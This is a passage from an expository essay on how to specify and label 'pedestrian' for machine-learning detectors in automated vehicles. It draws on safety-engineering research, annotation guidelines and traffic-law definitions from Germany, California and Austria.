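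"The component shall detect pedestrians" fails on all three. Readers can disagree about whether it covers wheelchair users, and the sentence gives them no way to find out. Testers cannot count the pedestrians the component missed unless they can say which images contain pedestrians.

### What safety engineers lose without a specification

In a project that follows ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, engineers start with the hazards, derive safety requirements from them, and refine these in stages down to individual pieces of software. They check each stage's result against the previous stage's specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that this procedure assumes complete specifications. They argue that "pedestrian" cannot be completely specified, because nobody knows the full set of necessary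 and sufficient conditions for being one. Rules seem to capture such categories only in part, so developers also need examples.

A training set cannot replace the specification. The specification applies to every possible input, including images nobody has collected, while a training set is a finite sample that may not represent them. Training a model also does not verify it, because training more or less guarantees that the model fits its training examples.

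To measure the loss, Salay and Czarnecki scored the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software. Verification here means checking a design or program against its specification, for example by inspection, and testing means running it. Let *C*(*m*) be 1 if engineers can still use method *m* in a given situation, and 0 if they cannot. Let *R*(*m*, *a*) be 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at risk level *a*, and 1 if it merely recommends it. The score for that level is

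*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*), summed over all methods *m* of the given type

and the table gives the average over the standard's four risk levels.

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Most detectors are neural networks, which people cannot interpret by reading them. A full specification would preserve almost all of the testing methods for these detectors but only about a quarter of the verification methods. The table has no row for a neural network without a specification. If lacking both interpretability and a specification can only rule out more methods than lacking one, the scores would be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These figures depend on Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of which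 methods still apply, and they do not account for how many faults each method would find. They are still a good reason to specify as much as possible.

### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose weakening what ISO 26262 requires. The developer would write the strongest partial specification she can, together with requirements for the data. A partial specification states a condition that every correct output must meet, but it may permit several outputs for the same legitimate input, where a complete specification permits exactly one. It can therefore allow either answer for a walking robot and still permit only the correct one for a man crossing the road.

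Let *F*(*I*) be the answer, yes or no, that a classifier gives when asked whether image *I* shows a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki describe several kinds of condition, including these:

- With a sufficient condition, if *I* meets the condition, then *F*(*I*) must be yes. Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture.
- With a necessary condition, *F*(*I*) may be yes only if *I* meets the condition. Their example is being less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall.
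- An invariant is a change *g* to the image that must not affect the answer, so that *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every *I*. Examples are moving the contents of the image one pixel to the right and adding snow.

The conditions about limbs and height are claimed to hold only with high likelihood, and that caution is justified. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, measured 2.72 metres. A shop mannequin has all the required limbs, and so does a person standing astride her bicycle at a red light. Her case is doubtful, but a condition intended for clear cases has settled it, probably without anyone having considered her.

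Engineers can still use rough conditions to look for wrong labels in a dataset, generate test images, guide training and monitor the detector while the vehicle drives. For example, a monitor could report a fault whenever the detector labels something three metres tall as a pedestrian.

An invariant needs a stated range. Without one, the classifier must still answer yes after 1,920 one-pixel shifts have moved the pedestrian out of an image 1,920 pixels wide. This is the sorites argument from the cycling example, applied to pixels. Snow raises the same difficulty, since a few flakes should not change the answer but a blizzard hides the pedestrian.

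### Legs, heads and other undefined terms

Salay and Czarnecki also write the condition about limbs in formal logic: an object is a pedestrian if the image contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head that connect in the right way. The logic is exact, but no program can evaluate the formula until someone defines "leg", which is no easier to define than "pedestrian". The definition would have to include a runner's carbon-fibre blade and a leg under a long skirt, but exclude a table leg. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

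One proposal is to write the requirement in a notation closer to the input, such as a jointed wire-frame figure that software can fit to the pixels. A model of this kind had already worked for pedestrian detection, but engineers train part of it on examples, so the definition again depends on examples. A height limit is easier to connect to sensor data because a laser scanner can measure height once the software has decided where the object begins and ends.

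In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) explicitly tie the meaning of a requirement's words to example images. They write requirements in the form "If *precondition*, then the component shall *postcondition*", and build the preconditions from a fixed glossary. They then label training images with the glossary terms, use the labelled images to adapt an image generator, and prompt it with a precondition to produce new test images. If the component's output for one of these images breaks the postcondition, they have found a fault. They tried 23 requirements on four datasets, one of them from driving, and report that the generated images were realistic and varied and revealed faults.

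In Mozumder and colleagues' driving example, the component shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The requirement comes from a Virginia law against following too closely. They deliberately made it weaker than the law, so that anything that breaks the requirement also breaks the law. The requirement is easy to check, but it can be wrong at low speeds. At 18 kilometres per hour a car covers 10 metres in two seconds, so a car crawling along in a queue could keep the recommended two-second gap and still break the requirement by accelerating.

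"In the same lane" is not clear-cut either. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) quotes a practitioner who asked which lane a car is in while it changes lanes, and where annotators should then place the other vehicles, and who said such cases caused a lot of confusion. A glossary tied to labelled images has the same problem.

### From "shall detect pedestrians" to a set of checks

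Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements that developers work from. Their running example starts with a vehicle 50 metres from a crossing, whose detector must identify the pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. They refine this in stages:

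1. Every box that the detector draws must be no more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that can contain the whole pedestrian.
2. The component must determine positions to within 5 pixels, and identify the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
3. It must do so throughout the range of lighting in which the system operates, and whatever the person's pose.
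4. If the detector must place people to within 50 centimetres, annotators need a rule about which point of the body to mark, such as the part nearest the roadway.

These requirements are much better than the original sentence, but they still have gaps. A tiny box on the wrong side of the street would satisfy the rule about boxes on its own. The figure of 0.93 is less demanding than it looks, because if somebody is present in only 5 percent of the images, a component that always reports an empty crossing is 95 percent accurate. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. The wording also changes between the stages from "pedestrian" to "person". A cyclist is a person, so the accuracy requirement doesn't depend on who counts as a pedestrian, which is fine unless the planner needs that distinction.

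Suppose the planner does need it, and the developer adopts the labelling rule that a person with one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. As a sufficient condition the rule is simple to apply, but it also turns a motorcyclist into a pedestrian whenever he puts a foot down at a junction, so it needs an exception. It would be a poor necessary condition, since runners have both feet off the ground for part of every stride. With the rule in place, and some invented figures, the requirement might become:

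| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| The requirements apply when the vehicle is 20 to 50 metres from a marked crossing, to everyone on the crossing or within 2 metres of it. | Measure the distances with a laser scanner. |
| A person with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, unless seated on or in a motor vehicle. | Two annotators label the same images separately, and the tester compares their answers. |
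| A detection counts if the box contains the whole person and is at most 10 percent larger in each dimension than the smallest box that does. | Compare it with the annotator's box. |
| The component detects at least 99 percent of pedestrians, and at least 95 percent of its "pedestrian" boxes contain one. | Count both on a test set that played no part in training. |
| Both rates hold for each listed pose and level of light. | Repeat the count for each group. |

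A tester can check every row. To show the 99 percent rate with 95 percent confidence, for example, she needs about 300 independently chosen pedestrians without a miss. The set is still incomplete, because it doesn't specify how to classify a wheelchair user whose feet are on the footrests. Someone must also decide whether an electric scooter with a seat is a motor vehicle.

### When the foot is out of sight

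The rule about feet is precise when applied to the street itself, but annotators work from images. A parked car may hide the cyclist's legs, or she may be too far away for her feet to be seen clearly. If a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, a shoe 5 centimetres above the road and 50 metres away leaves a gap of less than two pixels. Two annotators who know the rule can then label the same woman differently, and researchers can measure how often people disagree about such images.

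The change is still an improvement, because a better view will now usually settle whether the woman was a pedestrian. Before the developer stipulated the rule, no view could have settled it. Most of the remaining doubt is therefore of a kind that engineers know how to reduce.

The developer has to say what annotators should do in the meantime. She could limit the rule to a *visible* foot on the ground, which any annotator can apply, but the woman's class would then depend on where other people have parked, and it may change from one camera to the next. Or annotators could consult later frames or a second camera. Their labels would then be correct for the actual scene, but a detector that sees only one image would sometimes lack the information to match them, so a tester should not expect a perfect score. Annotators could also record that the feet are out of sight, which takes more time but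 keeps guesses out of the reference labels.

### Human performance as the standard

The invariants still need a range. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set it by experiment, on the principle that a change to an image should not affect the software's decision if it does not affect people's. They measure the visual change on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = 1 − VIF

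where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing estimate of how much of the original image's quality remains. If people cannot see the change, or if it improves the image, Δ is 0. They then define two kinds of requirement, each of which applies up to a limit on Δ:

- Correctness-preservation: the component must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: the component must keep its original answer as often as it does when the change is minimal. Testers don't need correct labels for this.

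An example from Hu and colleagues shows how the two requirements differ. They gave ResNet50, an image classifier, three photographs of cars and six versions with altered brightness. It recognised the car in one third of the originals and one third of the altered versions, so it satisfied correctness-preservation despite being wrong most of the time. It kept its original answer for all three of the slightly altered images but for only five of the six altered images overall, so it failed prediction-preservation. Neither requirement sets a minimum accuracy, so the developer must add one.

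To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then had to choose "car" or "not car". The experiment covered eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and altered contrast, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. They sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for where people's performance dropped significantly. For frost, the limit was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for keeping the same answer. In a second dataset, with much smaller and blurrier images, both frost limits were 0.61. The limits therefore apply only to similar images and the same task, so a developer would have to repeat the experiment with images of pedestrians from her own cameras.

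None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested satisfied the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but some of the shortfalls were small. Under frost, ResNet50's accuracy at telling cars from other things fell only from 99.57 to 99.07 percent, and several other models nearly satisfied prediction-preservation. The test is also severe. Passing requires 95 percent confidence that a model did no worse, so a model whose accuracy was exactly unchanged would usually fail.

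### When people disagree

The frost limit shows how much frost people can see through. It doesn't show whether a golf cart is a car, because the dataset's own list of classes determined the correct answers and participants could not reply that a case was unclear. Suppose that a proportion *p* of people would call some object a car when they see it plainly. Two people chosen at random then give the same answer with probability

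*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

which is 0.98 for an ordinary car with *p* = 0.99, but only 0.5 when people divide evenly. Since no participant saw both versions of a photograph, Hu and colleagues had to compare answers from different people, and disagreement about the category would look like a failure to keep the same answer even without any frost.

Berry's broader proposal, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, has the same difficulty. He suggests specifying a learned component by a set of measures, the values that count as acceptable, and the facts about its use that justify those values. His main measures are recall, the share of correct items that the component finds, and precision, the share of the items it returns that are correct. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images contain stop signs, and that the component returns 400 images, 190 of which contain them. Its recall is 95 percent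 and its precision is 47.5 percent. That may be acceptable for collecting training images, since people can remove the wrong ones, but a vehicle that braked for so many false detections would cause collisions.

Berry suggests basing the acceptable values on human performance. Each expert who helps produce the reference labels is scored against them, and the average score becomes the target. He guesses that people would score about 99 percent on stop signs, which have a nearly fixed design. But suppose three experts label doubtful pedestrians, each is independently as likely to say yes as no, and the majority decides. Each expert will match the majority 75 percent of the time, because her own vote counts towards it, while a component with no vote will match it only 50 percent of the time. The experts will therefore appear to perform better than the component, even though these images have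 no right answer.

How experts resolve disagreements also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30 percent fewer errors after the researchers replaced the majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels that the same specialists had settled by adjudication. Specialists who confer can notice a fact that one of them missed. When they agree on the facts but are unsure whether the word applies, conferring can only produce a decision, which the developer should write into the requirement. Where people remain divided, the developer can accept either class and require only that the component detect the person.

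### What practitioners report

Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in seven group sessions in 2021 and 2022. One participant thought the classical way of breaking down requirements could not capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour, and expected to start with a rough set and learn from real-world tests how the vehicle should behave. Participants found it especially hard to derive requirements for data and labels from requirements for the vehicle. One said their company specifies many classes because nobody knows which ones future projects will need. Another wondered what would count as covering "pedestrian children", and whether to divide the cases by the size of the bounding box, the surrounding conditions or the variety of children.

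For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations, and asked about the instructions that annotators receive. Gaps in the coverage of unusual cases came up in 16 of the interviews. Teams often revised their instructions only after annotators had run into a gap, which left earlier and later labels inconsistent. One participant saw a contradiction between keeping guidelines concise and covering every detail. Another said that unambiguous requirements are impossible because images are inherently ambiguous.

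Saeeda and colleagues give the example of labelling instructions that leave it unclear whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. The difficulty comes from a gap in the instructions that one sentence could have filled. Construction workers are a familiar sight and often easy to see, so neither open texture nor a poor image explains it. Saving on such work can be expensive, since one participant estimated that correcting errors caused by a tight budget costs three times as much as labelling properly at the start.

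Both studies relied on experts selected by the researchers, and Habibullah and colleagues recruited theirs largely through their own contacts. The studies are good evidence that these problems occur in industry, but they provide little evidence of how common the problems are.

### A template for annotation requirements

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, proposes writing the instructions as two documents. In the first, the carmaker, its suppliers and the annotation company agree on what the labels are for, which classes to use, how to check quality and who may change the rules. The second lists the rules, each written as "When *trigger*, in *context*, the annotator shall *action*, with *constraint*" and accompanied by a reason, a test and a picture.

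Their worked example is an emergency braking system. A pedestrian is any live person on foot, including someone pushing a bicycle, and a rider is any person on a small vehicle such as a bicycle, electric scooter or skateboard. Annotators label a wheelchair user as a rider and add the attribute "wheelchair", because wheelchairs move more slowly than bicycles. Rahimi and colleagues build their definitions from material on the Web, and Berry quotes their requirement to detect "pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and on a wheelchair". A tester could check either definition, but a person on a scooter is a rider under the first and a pedestrian under the second. Anyone comparing two detectors' scores for "pedestrian" therefore has to find out which definition each developer used.

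One rule requires the annotator to draw the box around a pedestrian's full estimated body when the lower half is hidden. The box must include the estimated position of the feet on the ground, because the software that predicts the person's path needs that point. The rule is clear and well justified, but it applies only after the annotator has decided that the person is a pedestrian, and under the one-foot rule that decision depends on the feet she cannot see.

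Peng and colleagues evaluated the format against a list of 18 types of annotation error from earlier research and found that it addresses at least one cause of each type. The agreement between the companies covers 29 of the 44 causes, and the individual rules cover 18, which suggests that many errors begin before anyone draws a box. However, the researchers did the matching themselves and acknowledge that it may reflect their bias. Informal feedback from industrial partners was positive, but nobody had yet measured whether annotators who use the format make fewer mistakes.

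A woman standing astride her bicycle at a red light seems to fit the definitions of both pedestrian and cyclist, because she is on her feet and on a bicycle. In Peng and colleagues' example, annotators must flag ambiguous images, and engineers discuss them with the annotation company in a weekly call. Until they decide how to label her image, testers have no correct label to score the detector against.

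## Using traffic-law definitions of road users

Legislators have already decided many borderline cases, because police officers and judges need to know whether someone with a bicycle has the duties of a cyclist or of a pedestrian. A developer can use some of these decisions in her perception requirement, which saves work and lets her cite a public source for her choices, but few of the legal definitions will work in a detector as they stand.

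### How statutes sort road users

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), drawn up in Vienna to make traffic rules more uniform, defines vehicles broadly. In the text published by Overheid.nl (2016), a Dutch government site, a motor cycle is any two-wheeled vehicle with "a propelling engine", except for a moped. On a literal reading, this definition includes a stand-up electric scooter unless it counts as a moped. The treaty text published by the United Nations allows states to treat mopeds "exactly as cycles" in their own traffic law. States can also declare that they will treat mopeds as motor cycles under the convention. Developers who want a class boundary from the convention will therefore need national law to supply much of it.

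German law starts from an even broader definition. *Verkehrsrecht*, a textbook for police officers (Conrads, Brutscher and Haupt, 2023), defines a vehicle as any object that serves to move about on land, whatever propels it. Roller skates would fit this definition, but Section 24 of the German road traffic rules (Bundesministerium der Justiz) provides that they are "nicht Fahrzeuge" (not vehicles), along with manual wheelchairs, sledges, prams, kick scooters, children's bicycles, inline skates and similar unpowered devices. The rules for pedestrians apply to their users instead. This provision is a deeming clause, meaning that officials must treat something as inside or outside a category whatever people ordinarily call it.

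Section 467 of the California Vehicle Code, by contrast, extends "pedestrian" beyond a person who is "afoot" to anyone using a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle. It also includes riders of self-balancing two-wheeled devices such as the Segway, and people who use a powered wheelchair because a physical disability prevents them from getting about otherwise.

| Road user | Germany | California |
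|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | On foot, with extra rules about where to walk | Pedestrian |
| Manual wheelchair user | Pedestrian rules apply | Pedestrian |
| Powered wheelchair user | May go where pedestrians may, at walking pace | Pedestrian, if a disability makes the wheelchair necessary |
| Rider of a stand-up electric scooter | Drives a motor vehicle, which has its own ordinance | Not a pedestrian |
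| Child on a toy car pushed along with the feet | Pedestrian rules apply, if the car counts as a "similar" device | Pedestrian |
| Child on a small bicycle | Pedestrian rules apply | Not a pedestrian |

The two systems classify people pushing bicycles and manual wheelchairs in the same way. They differ on a child riding a small bicycle and on a Segway rider, who is a pedestrian in California but the driver of a motor vehicle in Germany. The German list has borderline cases too, since section 24 does not specify the size at which a children's bicycle counts as an ordinary one.

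The German rules don't expressly cover a woman who waits astride her bicycle at a red light, but several are relevant to her. Anyone who rides a bicycle must obey the lights for vehicles, and may take their feet off the pedals only if the state of the road requires it. Nobody is likely to read the rule about feet as forbidding a cyclist to put a foot down at a red light, though it literally does, for the sort of reason Fuller gave about the passenger asleep in the station. The rule still implies that people can take their feet off the pedals and remain cyclists. The woman is also waiting in the carriageway, which people on foot may walk along only where there is no pavement or verge. These rules support labelling her a cyclist. A requirement that labelled everyone with a foot on the ground a pedestrian would contradict them, and a planner that used that label to look up her duties would predict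 that she will follow the pedestrian light.

### Criteria that a camera cannot see

Germany created a separate class for electric scooters in its ordinance on small electric vehicles, the *Verordnung über die Teilnahme von Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen am Straßenverkehr* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2019). As amended in 2026, the ordinance covers electric vehicles with a design speed of more than 6 and at most 20 kilometres per hour. Only self-balancing vehicles may have a seat. All vehicles must have a steering or holding bar at least 70 centimetres long, or 50 centimetres if there is a seat. The motor's continuous power may not exceed 500 watts, or 1,400 watts if at least 60 percent of it is used for balancing. The vehicle may be at most 70 centimetres wide, 1.4 metres high and 2 metres long, and may weigh at most 55 kilograms without the rider.

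This definition is exact, but a camera and a laser scanner can check only part of it. They can check for a seat and estimate the dimensions, but they cannot measure the weight, the motor's power or the design speed. Watching the scooter move helps only a little. A scooter travelling at 12 kilometres per hour on level ground could have a top speed of 20 or 45. A reading of 30 would be evidence that the scooter falls outside the class, unless it was going downhill.

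The scooter must also carry an insurance sticker, but a small sticker is hard to make out at 50 metres, and the scooter may be facing the wrong way for it to be visible. If the scooter has no sticker, the rider is breaking the law, but the car still has to detect her.

A recent amendment moved the legal boundary without changing anything visible. The Bundesrat's *Verordnung zur Änderung der Elektrokleinstfahrzeuge-Verordnung und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) replaced "not less than 6" kilometres per hour with "more than 6", so a device with a top speed of exactly 6 left the class. A detector also cannot apply California's condition about powered wheelchairs, because no sensor can detect whether the person in the wheelchair would have been able to walk.

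The developer can replace the legal definition with one based on visible features, such as "a person standing on a wheeled board with a handlebar". Annotators could apply it from an image, and it would include most of the scooters the ordinance covers. It would also include some that are too powerful to meet the legal definition, which is probably an advantage. The planner has to allow for a fast scooter whether or not it is legal, and can measure its speed.

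### One person under several headings

Even if a detector could apply the legal criteria, its labels might not suit the planner, because legislators define road users to allocate right of way, licences or liability. The German scooter is a motor vehicle under the ordinance's first section. It needs an operating permit, and its rider must be at least 14. But bicycle parking rules and cycling bans also apply to it, and its rider follows the bicycle symbol at traffic lights. Where a sign bans all vehicles, the rider may get off and push it. The amending regulation moves the rules of conduct into the general traffic rules, where they will resemble those for cyclists as far as possible.

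In March 2026 the German government sent parliament a bill on liability for accidents involving small electric vehicles, the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026). It reports 180,000 insured electric scooters in 2020 and 990,000 in 2023. A developer who used 2020 data to estimate how often her vehicles would meet a scooter could therefore have been wrong by a factor of about five by 2023.

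Some legal classifications would be absurd as labels. German traffic law applies the rules for vehicle traffic to a man leading a horse along the road and to a column of people marching in close formation. This is sensible, because a horse or a column takes up room on the carriageway as a vehicle does, but the man and the marchers are on foot, and a car could injure any of them. Conversely, according to Conrads and colleagues, inline skaters remain pedestrians even where a sign allows them to skate on the carriageway, where they may be moving as fast as the cyclists beside them.

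Statutes therefore use "pedestrian" to determine which rules apply to a person. The planner needs that information at a crossing, but it also has to predict where the person will go, and it needs input showing that there is a person to protect.

### Courts decide afterwards

When a new case reaches a court, the judges hear argument and can obtain evidence about the device. In 2025 Austria's highest administrative court had to decide whether a Bobby Car, a plastic toy car that small children push along with their feet, was a vehicle after someone had fitted it with an electric drive that gave it a design speed of 40 kilometres per hour. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ra 2023/02/0104* (2025) reports an argument that it was not. The explanatory notes to the Austrian statute exclude devices that serve play and leisure rather than mainly a transport need, or that take special skill to use. The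 court rejected the argument. According to the headnote, published by the legal database gesetzefinden.at (2025), a device with such a design speed can be used only on a carriageway and evidently serves mainly as transport, even if people also play with it.

This case resembles Hart's example of a toy car in the park, except that the car had a larger motor. The statute's purpose helped the judges, but they also relied on the car's design speed, which a detector could not have seen. The converted car might look much like an ordinary toy to a camera.

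Austrian lawyers have argued over wheelchairs in the same way. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2023020001* concerns an electric wheelchair that a lower court had treated as a small device intended mainly for use off the carriageway. The appellant argued that it was a vehicle intended in principle for the carriageway and that its user could take it onto the pavement only by exception. A headnote at JUSLINE, another legal database, supports the narrower reading of "wheelchair". If the word in the general definition already covered powered wheelchairs, the legislature would not have needed a special rule to spare their users from driving in the road. According to a second JUSLINE headnote, users of manual wheelchairs count as pedestrians whether they propel themselves or someone pushes them.

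Inferring the meaning of one clause from another is normal legal reasoning, but it takes time and requires the full statute. The Bobby Car case has a 2023 file number and was decided in April 2025. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres each second, and its software has to respond within a fraction of a second.

The comparison with courts can be overstated, because human drivers have no more time to decide than the software does. Several rules for drivers use criteria that a driver can see. Under section 26 of the German rules, drivers must let pedestrians and wheelchair users cross at a marked crossing if those people "erkennbar" (recognisably) want to use it. A group counts as a close formation only if other road users can clearly recognise it as one. Developers will generally find such rules easier to use than the definitions written for manufacturers and insurers.

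### What the law does supply

Statutes are more useful to the developer as a source of duties than of labels. Section 26 specifies whom the vehicle must let cross, and requires it to approach at moderate speed when they want to cross and to wait if necessary. This duty covers someone pushing a bicycle over the crossing, but the section does not mention a cyclist riding over it, whom the vehicle must still avoid hitting. The developer therefore knows that the difference between pushing and riding determines whether the duty applies at the crossing, and can decide whether to rely on that difference or have the vehicle stop for both.

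Deeming clauses also settle cases that argument about ordinary meaning would leave open. Whether a child on a kick scooter is a pedestrian has no clear answer, but Germany decided which rules apply. Liechtenstein's traffic rules, published at gesetze.li, put roller skates and kick scooters in a third class, "vehicle-like devices", instead of either of the usual two. The Vienna Convention now has a similar clause for automated vehicles, a new Article 34 *bis* that appears in the United Nations list of changes to the treaty. Under it, a vehicle satisfies the requirement to have a driver while it uses an automated driving system that meets the applicable national rules, whether or not software is a driver in the ordinary sense.

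A legislature can also change its decision openly. *Neue Regeln für E-Scooter, E-Mopeds und E-Bikes* (klimaaktiv mobil) explains that Austria's 2026 reform classifies electric mopeds as motor vehicles. In an April debate in the upper house of the Austrian parliament, one speaker said that electric mopeds would have the same rights and duties as mopeds, but that this part of the reform would not take effect on 1 May because food couriers needed time to adapt (Bundesrat, 2026). The reform changes the legal category of the same vehicles, and anyone can find out what changed and why. Most companies cannot offer as much information about a class definition.

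A definition can come from a public source and still be wrong for perception. If the developer adopts the German treatment of children's bicycles, she can cite section 24, but she still has to show that a detector that groups a six-year-old cyclist with people on foot lets the planner predict the child's speed well enough.

### How much interpretation one rule needs

Researchers at Braunschweig and their colleagues tried to turn section 26 into explicit driving behaviour. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, used an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of things and relations that a program can reason with. They first worked through the rule as a German lawyer would, by stating the question, defining the legal conditions, applying these to the case and drawing the result. They then wrote the outcome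 as formal rules, which in outline run:

1. If the crossing's road markings and its blue sign are present and the car is near, there is a valid pedestrian crossing.
2. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
3. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car must keep its lane and stop.

The second rule is an assumption. Section 26 requires a recognisable wish to cross, so Salem and colleagues had to choose a sign of that wish, and they used the pedestrian's position. A pedestrian counted as "near" depending on which cell of a simple grid around the car they occupied.

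The rules were tested on two scenes at a T-junction. In one, a pedestrian walks straight onto the crossing, and the program correctly infers that the car must stop. In the other, the pedestrian starts from the pavement between the car and the crossing and crosses the road there. She is not in the cell the rules require for inferring an intention to cross, so the program lets the car continue at its desired speed, and they collide. The rules were logically consistent, so checking them for contradictions could not reveal that one of the assumptions was unsafe.

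Salem and colleagues repaired the specification by removing the condition about position. German courts have in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross without using the markings, which gives this change some support. But the car now stops for every pedestrian standing on the pavement near the crossing, including someone waiting for a friend. The next version would need further evidence, such as posture, and each addition brings another term to define.

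All this work went into defining "near" and "intends to cross", but the ontology uses "pedestrian" without defining it, describing the class as "a pedestrian standing at the pedestrian crossing". The published rules also mention only pedestrians, whereas section 26 protects wheelchair users by name. If a detector followed the annotation scheme that labels wheelchair users as riders, the second rule would not apply to them, and the car would have no instruction to stop. The error would come from combining a statute with a class list that classifies people differently.

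Salem and colleagues demonstrate that someone who sees the car fail can find the assumption responsible and change it. They criticise direct translations of traffic law into logic because these hide such assumptions inside the formulas. They acknowledge that two scenes are too few to show how well the method would work for a whole city, and they do not claim that formal rules guarantee legal compliance.

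A developer who sells across Europe has to deal with several sets of legal definitions. In the European Union, approval of an automated vehicle depends on its following local traffic rules, which Salem and colleagues point out the member states have not harmonised. Germany's scooter class ends at 500 watts and 20 kilometres per hour for ordinary scooters, while Austria allows scooters of up to 600 watts and 25 kilometres per hour on most carriageways, according to a headnote at gesetzefinden.at. A scooter allowed in Salzburg could therefore fall outside the German class once it crosses into Bavaria. Retraining the detector for each country would make little sense, so the developer would do better to define its classes by what sensors can observe and keep each country's legal consequences in a separate table for the planner.

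## Choosing classes, attributes and broader fallback classes

A developer who defines her classes by what sensors can observe still has to decide how many to have. An extra class gives the planner a distinction it may use, but it also divides the training examples into smaller groups and gives annotators another boundary to judge. A distinction is probably worth a class if the planner would act differently on it and the sensors can detect it. A police officer directing traffic passes this test, because the car has to obey her. Men and women often look different to a camera, but the planner should treat them alike, so separate classes wouldn't help.

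Sensor data may not support a distinction that would be useful for planning. For *SemanticKITTI* (2019), Behley, Garbade and colleagues had annotators label each point in more than 43,000 laser scans from in and around Karlsruhe. Most of the classes came from two camera datasets, but a single scan has too few points on a cyclist to tell the person from the bicycle, so the annotators labelled both together as "bicyclist" instead of using a separate rider class. For work with single scans, Behley and colleagues reduced the original 28 classes to 19 by leaving out three and merging six classes of moving objects with their non-moving counterparts.

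Merging classes later takes much less work than splitting them. A programmer can merge "moving car" into "car" with one line of code, but to separate buses from trams in a class that contains both, someone has to look at every object in it again. This partly justifies the practice of one company in Habibullah and colleagues' interviews, which specifies many classes because nobody knows which ones future projects will need. But merging can only remove the boundary between two classes, not move it. If "bicyclist" includes people standing next to a bicycle, merging cannot reclassify them as pedestrians without also reclassifying the riders.

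### Attributes

An attribute is a property that annotators record alongside the class, such as a person's posture, mobility aid or carried object. Suppose each of these three has four possible values. If every combination were a class, the developer would need 64 classes for pedestrians alone, and 10,000 labelled pedestrians would average 156 per class. Some combinations, such as a seated wheelchair user with an umbrella, might have no examples. With attributes, she needs one class and three extra fields, and all 10,000 examples help to train that class. Mistakes about attributes also matter less, because a detector that misses a walking frame can still report a pedestrian to the planner.

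Attributes can describe the woman at the red light without classing her as a pedestrian or a cyclist. Annotators who disagree about her class could still agree that she is a person, is astride a bicycle, has one foot on the ground and is not moving. Those four facts are more useful to the planner than either label. Attributes have borderline cases too, such as someone half sitting on the crossbar. The planner's designers also have to decide what it should do with each combination of attributes that matters.

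Attributes also make a class boundary easier to change. Peng and colleagues' 2025 annotation scheme classes a wheelchair user as a "rider" with the attribute "wheelchair". A developer who prefers to count wheelchair users as pedestrians can reclassify them with a short program that searches for the attribute.

The only attribute in SemanticKITTI is whether something moves. Annotators labelled a person as moving if he moved at any time while the scanner observed him, so a man who walks up to the kerb and stops is still labelled "moving" in the scans where he stands still. This label may suit a planner that needs to identify things that can move, but it would mislead one that uses it to tell whether he is moving now. The distinction was also hard to learn. When Behley and colleagues gave the models several past scans and asked them to separate moving from non-moving things, the average score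 fell, mostly because of that task.

### Arm's reach and the "other" classes

Behley and colleagues published a written definition for every class. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Class | What it includes |
|---|---|
| person | People moving on their own legs, sitting, or in any unusual pose, but not "meant to drive a vehicle" |
| bicyclist | People riding a bicycle or standing within arm's reach of one |
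| bicycle | Bicycles that nobody is riding or standing near |
| other-vehicle | Caravans, trailers, larger buses, trams, trains, and any vehicle without a class of its own |
| other-structure | Tunnel walls, bridge posts, scaffolding and roofed bus stops, among others |
| other-object | Advertising columns and any object without a class of its own |

The arm's-reach rule makes the woman at the red light a bicyclist. It suits a laser scanner, which measures distance well but often cannot separate her from the bicycle. Read literally, though, the rule also includes a commuter waiting for his tram beside parked bicycles. The rule is also unclear about a woman who is walking and pushing her bicycle. She moves on her own legs, which makes her a "person", but she stays within arm's reach of a bicycle, although the rule for bicyclists mentions only standing. The annotators probably chose "bicyclist"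 for her, but the definitions do not require it.

The three "other" classes are for unclear cases and for things that have no class. Behley and colleagues introduced them so that annotators could label doubtful points and then hide them. Annotators hid the parts of a scene they had already labelled to avoid overwriting them by accident. Doubtful points left unlabelled would have stayed on the screen, got in the way and made the labels less consistent.

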